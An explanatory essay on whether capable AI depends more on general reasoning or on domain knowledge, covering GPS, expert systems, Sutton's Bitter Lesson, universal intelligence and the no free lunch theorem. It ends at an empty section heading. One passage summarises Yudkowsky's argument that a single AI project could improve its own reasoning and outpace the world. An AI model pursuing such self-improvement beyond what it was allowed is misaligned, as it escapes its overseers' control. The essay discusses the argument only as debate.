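# Whether advanced AI needs specialised expertise or general reasoning

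## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about what makes a system highly capable. Some credit general reasoning, the ability to draw inferences, plan and solve unfamiliar problems in any domain. Others credit domain knowledge, the facts, rules and practised judgement of one field, such as law or cardiology. The disagreement is nearly as old as AI research. It affects whether a hospital chooses a system for cardiologists or one for everybody, and where a developer invests.

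### Reasoning and knowledge

Suppose a client moves from one country to another in the middle of the year, sells a house, and needs to file a tax return. An average tax lawyer and a newcomer each prepare it. The newcomer reasons better than almost anyone but has never seen a tax return. The lawyer knows which forms apply, remembers that a certain relief has a deadline, and has a sense of which claims lead an inspector to write back. The newcomer may well notice a contradiction in the client's bank records that the lawyer misses, but cannot work out the tax rate by reasoning, because a legislature chose it and could have chosen another. The lawyer files the better return if they have only an hour and nothing to consult, but the outcome is much less clear with a good library and two weeks.

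Psychologists who study human intelligence draw a similar distinction, and some researchers trying to define machine intelligence have borrowed it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes a scoring scheme for artificial general intelligence, lists "General Knowledge" separately from "On-the-Spot Reasoning", the ability to solve novel problems without relying only on what one has already learned. General intelligence in this literature includes knowledge as well as reasoning. The scheme's standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which a system that reasoned superbly but knew nothing would not meet.

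Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, proposes a way to measure "crystallized" and "fluid" intelligence in a machine. Crystallized intelligence is the performance a system reaches with very little thinking, for instance in a single pass through a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that training adjusts). Fluid intelligence is whatever the system gains on top of that by using all the computing power it has for thinking. Cotton-Barratt admits that the two can't be cleanly separated. For example, a mathematician who already knows the existing theorems gets further with an hour of thought than one who has to rederive them.

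### Where specialisation enters a system

A generalist system is an AI system that its developer trains and sells for many domains. A specialist system has training, data, tools or instructions built for one domain, so the term covers very different products.

Specialisation can start at pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a broad body of data. A developer can instead train from the beginning on narrower data, such as court judgments or protein sequences. This is very expensive at the scale of the leading models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

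Post-training is the later training that shapes a pretrained model, either by having it imitate examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding it (reinforcement learning). A developer might fine-tune a generalist model on a large collection of radiological images, or reward it for correct answers on verifiable tasks, which are tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a proof or a program.

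Retrieval does not change the model. The system fetches documents while answering, so the model doesn't need to store their content in its parameters, the numbers set during training. An AI system that answers tax questions, for example, can use retrieval to look up this year's rates. Bengio and colleagues note that developers already give models access to external databases of recent facts, partly to keep the models up to date without repeating pretraining.

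The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, files, instructions and checks. A harness for tax work might hold a firm's own review checklist and stop a return from being submitted if its totals disagree.

Expertise can also be built into separate tools, such as a tax calculator, a chess engine or a program that predicts a protein's shape. A generalist model can call one of these and use the answer without containing any of the knowledge that produced it.

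Two people arguing about "specialised AI" may mean different things. One may mean a model trained almost entirely on case law, and the other a generalist model with a legal database and four pages of instructions. Evidence that the first is a bad investment has very little bearing on the second. It helps to distinguish the model from the system, because a specialist system can contain a generalist model. Bengio and colleagues call GPT-5 a model but ChatGPT a system, since it combines several models with a chat interface and web access.

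Whether a system counts as a generalist also depends partly on how finely one chooses to divide work into domains. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt models of its kind to many tasks, including designing new peptides. To someone outside biology, the same system looks highly specialised.

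### Three different questions

"Does advanced AI need specialised expertise?" can mean at least three things, and people often use evidence about one to argue about another.

The question can be about two systems built with the same amount of money, computing power and data. One developer uses all of these resources on a single domain, and the other spreads them over many. If the specialist system scores S in that domain and the general one scores G, the returns to specialisation there are S − G. The specialist gets more practice at what the test measures, which tends to make S − G positive. But training in one domain can also improve performance in another, which is called transfer, and enough transfer could make S − G zero or negative. Training in one domain can also harm performance in another (negative transfer), which raises S − G.

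Almost nobody runs this comparison cleanly, because specialised models usually build on general pretraining. A company that fine-tunes a generalist model for radiology spends a small sum on radiology, but its product also depends on the enormous sum somebody else spent on pretraining. If the product beats the generalist model it started from, the extra radiology training was worth having, but this doesn't show that a developer with the full sum should have spent it all on radiology.

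A buyer usually wants to know which of the systems on sale today does better, which is a different question. This comparison does not hold budgets equal. A generalist system may win at contract review because its developer spent a thousand times as much as a legal start-up spent on its specialist system, or because it came out six months later. A specialist system may win because it has access to files that no one else can get. Either result is a good guide to what to buy that month, but it is weak evidence about what makes systems capable.

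The remaining question is whether a very capable future system would still need expertise at all. Cotton-Barratt imagines a machine with an IQ of something like 300 whose knowledge of the world stops at the year 600. This "naive genius" would be superb at thinking through complicated problems but would know none of the standard answers. Cotton-Barratt thinks stored knowledge stays important even for systems far beyond human ability, because remembering is much more efficient than working everything out from first principles each time. That argument weakens as reasoning becomes more efficient. A separate obstacle is that no amount of reasoning can supply a fact that depends on somebody's decision, such as the tax rate, or on a measurement nobody has taken yet.

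The last question also depends on what "need" means. A system may need to have the knowledge in its parameters before the work arrives, or it may only need to be able to acquire it on demand. The newcomer with a library and a fortnight lacks the knowledge but can acquire it. If reading takes little enough time and money, a system that starts out ignorant of tax law could file returns as well as one that began with the law in memory, though the work would still require knowledge of tax law.

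A system probably needs some minimum of knowledge before it can look up the rest. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) proposes a Well-Formedness Threshold for each task, which is the minimum knowledge needed just to formulate it. For example, a newcomer who has never heard of tax reliefs will not look for one. Any plan to let a system look things up depends a good deal on how high this threshold is and whether broad general knowledge is enough to meet it.

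### From the General Problem Solver to language models

In 1957, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw began the General Problem Solver (GPS), the first serious attempt at a general reasoner on a computer. An earlier program of theirs could only prove theorems in propositional logic. They wanted GPS to handle many tasks with a few methods. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes its overall organisation.

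The main method was means-ends analysis, which *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) explains with the example of a journey. The program compares the present situation with the goal, finds the most important difference, and selects the action that best reduces it. Suppose a traveller in Pittsburgh wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The most important difference is the distance of more than 2,000 miles, and a flight best reduces it. But the traveller has no ticket and is not at the airport. Buying a ticket and getting to the airport become new problems, which the program tries to solve in the same way.

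Nothing in that procedure is specific to travel, and the designers kept the general program separate from knowledge of any particular subject. Newell's *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (1963) describes a core of about 4,700 words of computer memory that dealt only with "objects" and "operators" in the abstract. Whatever made up "knowing about chess" or knowing about logic belonged in a separate part, the task environment. That version had two complete task environments, one of about 2,100 words for symbolic logic and one of 900 words for missionaries and cannibals, a river-crossing puzzle. So the general program needed a hand-written supplement nearly half the size of its core before it could do any logic. It also couldn't set up a problem for itself. As Laird and Rosenbloom point out, a programmer had to decide beforehand which actions and which features of the situation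 mattered, which is often the hard part.

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, drew the opposite lesson. In 1965 he and colleagues at Stanford began DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. It was the forerunner of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum describe one of its problems, which was to identify a compound with twenty carbon atoms. Topology alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. The rules for how atoms bond cut that to 14,715,814, and rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum cut it to 1,284,792. First principles of chemistry only reduced the number to 1,074,648. Adding rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data left a single candidate.

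The list is striking, but it slightly overstates how much knowledge helped. The last step added a new measurement as well as the rules for interpreting it, so the new data also helped.

*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) gives a cleaner demonstration, using two medical programs. MYCIN diagnosed blood infections and meningitis. To build PUFF, which diagnosed lung disorders, engineers removed MYCIN's rules about infectious disease and added 55 rules obtained from one expert in lung physiology. This took fewer than 50 hours of the expert's time. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly a match was defined. The new rules had turned a program for infections into one for lungs without any change to the reasoning machinery. No medical textbook of the day contained those rules. Feigenbaum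 thought that much expert knowledge was like this: uncertain, learned from experience, and private because experts know more than they can say. A system that relies on looking up knowledge would have trouble with knowledge that nobody has written down.

From such cases Feigenbaum concluded that general problem-solvers were "too weak" to support high performance, and that "in the knowledge is the power". Ten years later Lenat and Feigenbaum turned this into the Knowledge Principle, which states that a system is highly competent mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use. They estimated that for many useful tasks a program would need between 50 and 1,000 rules to match a competent practitioner. They also suggested that researchers already had all the reasoning methods that intelligence required.

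Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledge in the same paper that expert systems were brittle. Just outside their field, where a person would fall back on common sense, the systems failed completely. A program for skin diseases, for example, might decide that an old car with reddish spots had measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed adding more knowledge, this time broad and everyday, perhaps a few million facts. Expert systems were also hard to maintain. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to configure the computers its customers ordered. Soloway and colleagues (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, that about half of them changed every year, and that the program was becoming increasingly difficult to alter.

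General methods returned with deep learning, the basis of modern systems, in which a neural network learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people. Large language models apply one such method to vast amounts of text and can then work in law, medicine and programming. Many researchers see this as confirmation of "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's 2019 essay in favour of general methods that make use of growing computing power. But the old positions don't map neatly onto the new systems. The core of GPS contained no knowledge of logic or chess, whereas a trained language model contains a great deal of both. The model learns by a general method but ends up with a large store of specific knowledge, which is close to what Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted, without the many people they needed to write rules.

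Their further claim, that reasoning methods were already good enough, has held up less well. Bengio and colleagues report large recent gains on hard problems in mathematics, science and software from models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. They also report that improvement comes increasingly from what developers do after pretraining. This includes giving a model more computing power while it answers, which aims to improve general reasoning, and refining it for specific tasks.

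## The case for general reasoning

In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, had said on a podcast that the concept made no sense because human intelligence is specialised. Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

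According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general" in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. In principle, he wrote, a system with a general architecture can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He counts the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

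### General and universal intelligence

The term "universal intelligence" comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

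The agent, $\pi$, is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The environment, $\mu$, is whatever sends the observations and rewards. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess.

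$E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. The sum, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

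The weights are needed partly because infinitely many environments can't be averaged evenly. With these weights, agents also score higher if they prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

By this measure Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has almost no intelligence. If the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play adds at most $2^{-1000}$ to its score, whereas an environment that takes 10 bits to describe can add as much as $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024. Deep Blue scores very little outside chess. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that records which actions have been rewarded after which observations, takes the best one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner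 would be hopeless at chess, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it picks up simple regularities in a great many environments.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, criticises this heavy weighting because, by its calculation, environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Nobody can compute the complexity $K$ exactly, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the formula as a theoretical definition that cannot be used to evaluate real agents directly.

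Humans may not score especially well on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which is performance across all environments. Legg and Hutter describe the brain as "quite specialised", since much of it processes information from the human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher. So LeCun would have a good point if "general" meant "universal" in this sense. But Hassabis uses "general" in a weaker sense, to mean the capacity to learn any particular thing given enough resources. For example, a person who speaks no Finnish and can't play the organ may still be able to learn both.

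LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, but even if it is, its memory, time and attention are finite, so people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

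Most possible problems have no pattern to find, and no learner of any design could do well on them, so the small fraction that people can solve is less damning than it sounds. Legg and Hutter similarly left out environments that no computer could describe, because most of those would have little structure for an agent to learn from. The relevant measure is how well people do on problems that have some structure and that somebody might want solved.

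But the appeal to Turing machines gives Hassabis's case little support. The computer that ran the General Problem Solver was also a Turing machine, apart from its limited memory, and it could do nothing until someone programmed it. Being able to run any program is different from being able to find the right one, and a system that needed a billion years to learn tax law would be general in a sense that has no practical value. Hassabis needs evidence that brains learn unfamiliar things at a useful speed.

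### Brains that evolved for something else

In an exchange with Hassabis, LeCun used chess as an example of how limited people are, because computers play it so much better. Hassabis replied that it is remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as something animals do and humans can't, and a similar reply is that humans invented sonar, which finds submarines by their echoes.

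Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made much the same observation in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson thought this was very unlikely because he saw ability as mostly a large stock of separate pieces of knowledge that many people build up over time.

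Yudkowsky's argument starts from the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their lineages split only several million years ago, and a human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with a broadly similar layout. That was too little time for separate faculties for chemistry, contract law and rocket design to evolve, and natural selection could not have favoured them because no early human did any of these things. Yet humans now do all three and chimpanzees do none. So a fairly modest set of changes must have improved an ability that is useful nearly everywhere.

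If that is how it happened, a research team might find comparable improvements for a machine without first collecting the expertise of every profession. The machine would still need knowledge, but Yudkowsky expected a good enough reasoner to acquire it quickly. It could also apply its reasoning to AI research and use what it found to become a better reasoner. This is why he thought one project could get so far ahead of the others.

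The most serious objection is that the argument attributes to the brain something that culture did. Humans 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but built no aircraft. The difference now is the stock of tools, techniques, words and ideas that each generation inherits. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), partly with stories of European explorers stranded in places where local people lived comfortably. In the late 1840s, Sir John Franklin's crew starved in a part of the Canadian Arctic where Inuit had hunted for generations. The sailors were no less intelligent than the Inuit, but they didn't know how to live there and couldn't work it out in time.

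Yudkowsky's side sees the Moon landing as evidence that the human brain, which evolved in Africa, can solve problems far outside its original domain. The culture side emphasises that the American space programme depended on people who already knew about rockets, including engineers who had built them for Nazi Germany. The two sides disagree about whether human generality comes from the learning algorithm or from the data it learns from.

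Culture can't be the whole explanation. Scientists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by human speech and tools, and the chimpanzees did not learn to talk or do much else that children learn. Something about the human brain lets it absorb a culture and add to it. But the objection weakens the inference from evolution, because a small change that made our ancestors better at learning from each other could have let knowledge build up over a long time without making any individual much better at solving new problems alone.

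Language models developed since 2008 partly support both sides. Their breadth comes from one general training method, which is roughly what one would expect on Yudkowsky's view. But they also learned from vast amounts of human writing, so they inherited a culture too. A domain nobody has written about would distinguish the two views more clearly. If breadth comes mostly from the data, even a very capable model should struggle there at first.

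### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. When computing power is fixed, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

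Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving as computing power grows. Search means trying many possibilities, as a chess program does when it looks many moves ahead, and learning means improving from data or experience. The programs that beat the best humans at chess relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs mastered Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech-recognition competition in which some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Those entrants lost to statistical systems that used less knowledge of speech and much more computation.

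Sutton accepts that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term", but argues that such systems later stop improving and that their complicated design makes it harder to use more computing power. He wants developers to build in only the methods for discovering things and let the system make the discoveries. This is almost the reverse of what Lenat and Feigenbaum recommended in 1987.

The evidence in Sutton's essay is about whether knowledge should come from the programmer or the learning process. It has little bearing on whether a developer should train one system for many domains or one system for each, because each of his cases involves a single domain. A Go program that learns from its own games, for example, uses a very general method but still only plays Go.

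Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton but still argue for specialisation. They write that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. Developers' domain knowledge can therefore become less useful while a narrow training target remains just as useful. This seems right, and it means that *The Bitter Lesson* cannot settle the argument in favour of generalist systems, though people often cite it as if it did.

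These cases may not extend to every field. In chess and Go, a computer can play millions of games against itself and always determine who won, so more computing power produces more experience. A system for contract law can't generate experience as easily, because a program has no simple way to check whether a clause will hold up in court ten years from now. Sutton also concedes that human knowledge helps in the short term, which is the time scale that matters to a hospital that needs a system this year.

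### Tasks that lack training data

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo based an argument for generality on the shortage of experience. He distinguished two ways a system might come to do many tasks well. In the task-based approach, developers optimise it for each task separately. Ngo compared this to electricity, a very general technology that still requires somebody to design the lamp and the washing machine. In the generalisation-based approach, the system handles new tasks with little or no training on them because it can reuse what it learned elsewhere.

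Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful. He thought it would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the alternative did, and that it might automate most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics if developers could gather the right data. But he did not expect it to reach jobs like running a company. A chief executive decides on strategy, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches, and each of these depends on the industry, the firm's culture, its competitors, the government and how all of them will change over decades. No one can simulate all that well enough to generate practice runs. There are also far too few chief executives to learn from directly, since reinforcement learning often needed billions of steps for much simpler tasks.

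So a system that runs companies well would probably have to learn its skills on other tasks that have plenty of data. Ngo suggested, for instance, training it to follow instructions in a simulated world, where it might learn to plan and to adapt quickly even if the simulation looked nothing like a business. His precedent is humans, some of whom run companies well even though hardly any of our evolution or childhood consisted of practice at it.

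His other precedent was GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It was trained only to predict the next word in text, but it achieved the best results of its time on several language tasks without being trained for them. Its successor, GPT-3, went further. Developers have since mixed the two approaches. They still begin with broad pretraining, but then spend heavily on post-training, some of it for the very tasks they want to sell. When a current model does well at a job, an outsider often can't tell whether it generalised or the developer trained it on something very similar.

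Ngo regarded the approaches as ends of a spectrum, because people can divide up tasks in many ways. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, then beat opponents that play quite differently. One could describe this as a single task or as generalisation from one task to another.

A sceptic can accept that nobody has the data to train an AI chief executive directly and still doubt that general reasoning would fill the gap. People who run companies well have usually spent decades in business, often in one industry, and have never written down much of what they know. Feigenbaum said the same about the lung specialist whose rules went into PUFF. If the job depends on that kind of knowledge, the lack of data is a problem for a general reasoner too. It could be brilliant and still make the mistakes every newcomer makes, though perhaps for a shorter time. How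 short depends on how well skill transfers between domains, which researchers can measure.

### Inventions that cross fields

Design work provides a different argument for breadth, because a problem in one part of a project is sometimes easiest to fix in another. Suppose an engineer is building a device that sends data by laser. The work involves algorithms, optics, a programmable chip, calculating how much light will reach the receiver, and talking with the people who will use the device. The engineer is not the best person at any of these and may not be very good at some. But knowing something about all of them can help the engineer see that a different algorithm would fix a problem with the laser, or that a difficulty with the chip may disappear because the users never needed the speed they asked for.

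A team of specialists can miss solutions like these even if every member does excellent work. The laser expert looks for a better laser without knowing that the algorithm could change, and the programmer doesn't know that the laser has a problem. Either could ask the other, but only after suspecting that there is something to ask. It helps a great deal if one person or system has all the relevant information.

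Large projects do rely on specialists. No single person understands the whole of a 747, so engineers divide the aircraft into parts, agree on how the parts must fit together and meet often. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI in science and medicine, building the strongest specialists available and then deliberately engineering how they work together. Artificial specialists might also share what they know more fully than people can, since they could read everything the others have written. But somebody still has to choose how to divide the work and notice when the division was a mistake, and that seems to call for a generalist.

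The engineer's advantage, however, comes at least as much from knowledge as from reasoning. A brilliant reasoner who had never heard of programmable chips would not think of reprogramming one. Invention is therefore a good argument for generalist systems, which hold knowledge of many fields, but a weaker argument that reasoning can replace knowledge.

Hassabis has proposed a test of general intelligence based on invention. As the Chinese news report *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes it, developers would give an AI system all the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and nothing later. The system would then have to produce, without hints, what Albert Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. Hassabis regards original thought as the mark of real generality, and high scores on fixed sets of test questions as mere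 optimisation for narrow tasks. In January 2026 he told an audience at Davos that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026), although by October he expected AGI within two to three years.

The test does not show what reasoning can do without knowledge, since the system would start with more physics than any one person knew in 1900. Success would also be hard to interpret, because a model that has read everything might reach a discovery by joining ideas from distant fields, where a human scientist would have had to derive one of them afresh. Choosing a later discovery would make this shortcut less likely, because more of the intermediate steps would be missing from the training data. Failure would not show that the system lacks general intelligence, since almost every physicist alive in 1901 also failed to come up with special relativity.

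## The case for specialisation

LeCun's quarrel with Hassabis led Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun among them, to argue that developers should give up general intelligence as a goal and build specialised systems that learn quickly. They think the AI that folds proteins should be different from the one that folds laundry.

### From human limits to adaptable machines

Goldfeder and colleagues start their argument with people. They think evolution tuned humans for survival in the physical world, and they cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking, which feels easy to us, is much harder to build into a machine than chess, which feels hard. They also return to LeCun's point that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at the game only by human standards. On this view, people adapt well only to the kinds of task that mattered to their ancestors.

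The chess comparison isn't quite fair, because a chess program can examine millions of positions a second. Developers also need to know how a machine built for chess compares with an equally powerful one that learned chess along with everything else, and the chess comparison doesn't show that.

In biology, a species that can live in many environments tends to lack the best combination of traits for any one of them. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a similar pressure on AI systems, since buyers will neglect those that are too expensive or too inaccurate in the domain that matters to them. They argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among its tasks, the amount for each approaches zero as the number of tasks grows without limit, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it.

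That is true, but nobody proposes to train a system on infinitely many tasks, and with a finite number the result depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose that mastering any one of ten subjects takes 100 units of training, and that 80 of these cover skills all ten need, such as reading English and following an argument. One system could master all ten for 280 units (80 shared, plus 20 for each subject), whereas ten separate specialists would need 1,000. Specialising still has an advantage for a developer who has 280 units and cares about only one subject, because they could devote 200 to it after the shared part, compared with the generalist's 20. The returns to specialisation, S − G, depend on how much the extra 180 units improve performance, which probably varies a lot between subjects. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other in training, but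 they put more weight on the risk of negative transfer between tasks that compete.

Their alternative goal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills rather than test it on everything it ought to be able to do, because the list of tests would never end. They expect progress to come from self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting some parts from others, and from world models, which are internal simulations that a system can use to plan.

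A system like this would have to be a very good general learner, which is close to what Hassabis means by general intelligence. The main difference is that a system with SAI must learn quickly but only has to learn useful things, so the two sides are closer than they sound. A developer could make two copies of the same SAI and have one study proteins and the other learn to do laundry. Each copy would become a specialist, but building the original learner would be most of the achievement.

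Speed of learning is also hard to measure, because it depends on what the system already knows. A model that has read all of organic chemistry will learn a new branch of it faster than a model that hasn't, even if it is the worse learner. François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which SAI closely resembles, accounts for prior knowledge and experience, but the SAI measure does not. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful.

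Goldfeder and colleagues also say they agree with Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", but their example of AlphaFold fits it less well. They credit the system's success partly to an architecture chosen for protein folding, which builds in human knowledge.

Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, go further and recommend models that know one domain and are deliberately incompetent outside it. Their example, Mini-Enedina, has only 37.5 million parameters and learned from simulations of how beams bend under load. It predicts text in that domain almost perfectly, and all its outputs have a valid structure. They conjecture that for a fixed computing budget $B$, reliability $R$ and breadth $C$ obey

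$$R \cdot C \le f(B),$$

where $f$ grows with the budget. At the limit, a model that covered twice as many domains could be only half as reliable in each. They don't have a proof, and their argument for a closely related claim assumes that domains are sufficiently independent of each other, which is much of what the two sides dispute. Mini-Enedina doesn't settle it. An output can have a valid structure and still contain the wrong number, and the training data came from software that could already solve the beam equations. A generalist model could call that software.

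### The no free lunch theorem

Both papers appeal to the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Goldfeder and colleagues take it to mean that no general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem, and conclude that true generality isn't feasible.

The theorem concerns search. An algorithm tries one point after another, learns the value at each, and never tries the same point twice. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state it like this:

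$$\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \delta\big(k, c(Y(f,m,a))\big) = \sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \delta\big(k, c(Y(f,m,b))\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all functions from a finite set of points to a finite set of values, and $a$ and $b$ are any two search algorithms. $Y(f,m,a)$ is the list of values that $a$ has found after $m$ tries on the function $f$, and $c$ is any rule for scoring such a list. $\delta$ equals 1 if the score is $k$ and 0 otherwise, so each side counts the functions on which one algorithm scores exactly $k$, and the two counts are always equal.

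A small example illustrates this. Three points, A, B and C, are each either "yes" or "no", so there are eight possible functions. The goal is to find a "yes" in as few tries as possible, and the table compares two search orders.

| A | B | C | Tries needed in order A, B, C | Tries needed in order C, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | none succeeds | none succeeds |
| no | no | yes | 3 | 1 |
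| no | yes | no | 2 | 3 |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 2 |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

Each order of trying the points finds a "yes" on the first try for four of the eight functions, on the second for two and on the third for one, so each finds a "yes" within two tries for six of them. Choosing the second point based on the first answer doesn't help, because after a "no", four functions remain possible, and each of the two untried points is "yes" in exactly two of them.

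Now suppose the searcher knows that C is always "yes". Only four functions are left, and a search that starts at C succeeds on the first try for all of them. Searching in the order A, B, C takes one try on two of them, two tries on another and three on the last. Starting at C does worse on the four functions the searcher has ruled out. It finds a "yes" within two tries on only two of those functions, while the order A, B, C does so on three.

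The search that starts at C is a specialist, and the fact about C is its domain knowledge. So Goldfeder and colleagues are right that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its problems. But the no-free-lunch theorem alone doesn't show that generality isn't feasible, because it gives every possible function equal weight, and almost all possible functions are patternless.

Igel and Toussaint describe exactly when the result still holds for a smaller set of equally likely problems. All algorithms tie only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the points of any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. The set in which C is always "yes" is not closed, since swapping A and C turns "no, no, yes" into "yes, no, no". By Igel and Toussaint's formula, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions in the three-point case are closed, and the fraction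 shrinks very quickly as the number of points grows. Sets with realistic structure tend not to be closed either. For example, temperatures on a map change gradually from place to place, and shuffling the places would destroy that pattern.

It doesn't follow that a general learner will do well in the real world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) treats the equal weighting of all problems as a mathematical tool, not a description of the world. But he adds that showing the world's problems are unequal does not, by itself, establish anything about which algorithm to use. Performance depends on how well the algorithm matches the problems that actually arise, so the case for an algorithm has to include an argument that it matches them.

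Wolpert's theorem applies to specialists as much as to generalists. Suppose a laboratory tests five protein models on data they haven't seen and keeps the best one. Wolpert points out that, averaged over all possible problems, keeping the worst would work equally well on new cases. Nobody chooses models on that basis, so anyone who cites the theorem in favour of specialists must also be assuming something about real problems, usually that different domains have little structure in common.

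Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested something close to that assumption. They rearranged tables of data from unrelated fields, such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, as images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned from them well enough to generalise. They also found that GPT-3 assigns higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and that language models do so even before training. They conclude that real datasets from very different domains share a kind of simplicity, and that one learner biased towards simplicity can handle many of them.

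*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a related result. If simpler problems are more likely, some algorithms do better than others on average, although the ideal ones are computable only in the limit. Wolpert replies that work of this kind assumes a particular distribution of problems. It does, but some evidence supports this assumption, since real datasets are far easier to compress than random ones.

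None of this shows that a single trained model matches a specialist in the specialist's own field. Goldblum and colleagues show that one learning method can serve many domains, but a developer could use that method to train a separate model for each. The theorem rules out a system that is best at every conceivable problem, but it does not determine whether a system for law and medicine must be worse at law than a system for law alone.

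### Do mixture-of-experts models divide by subject?

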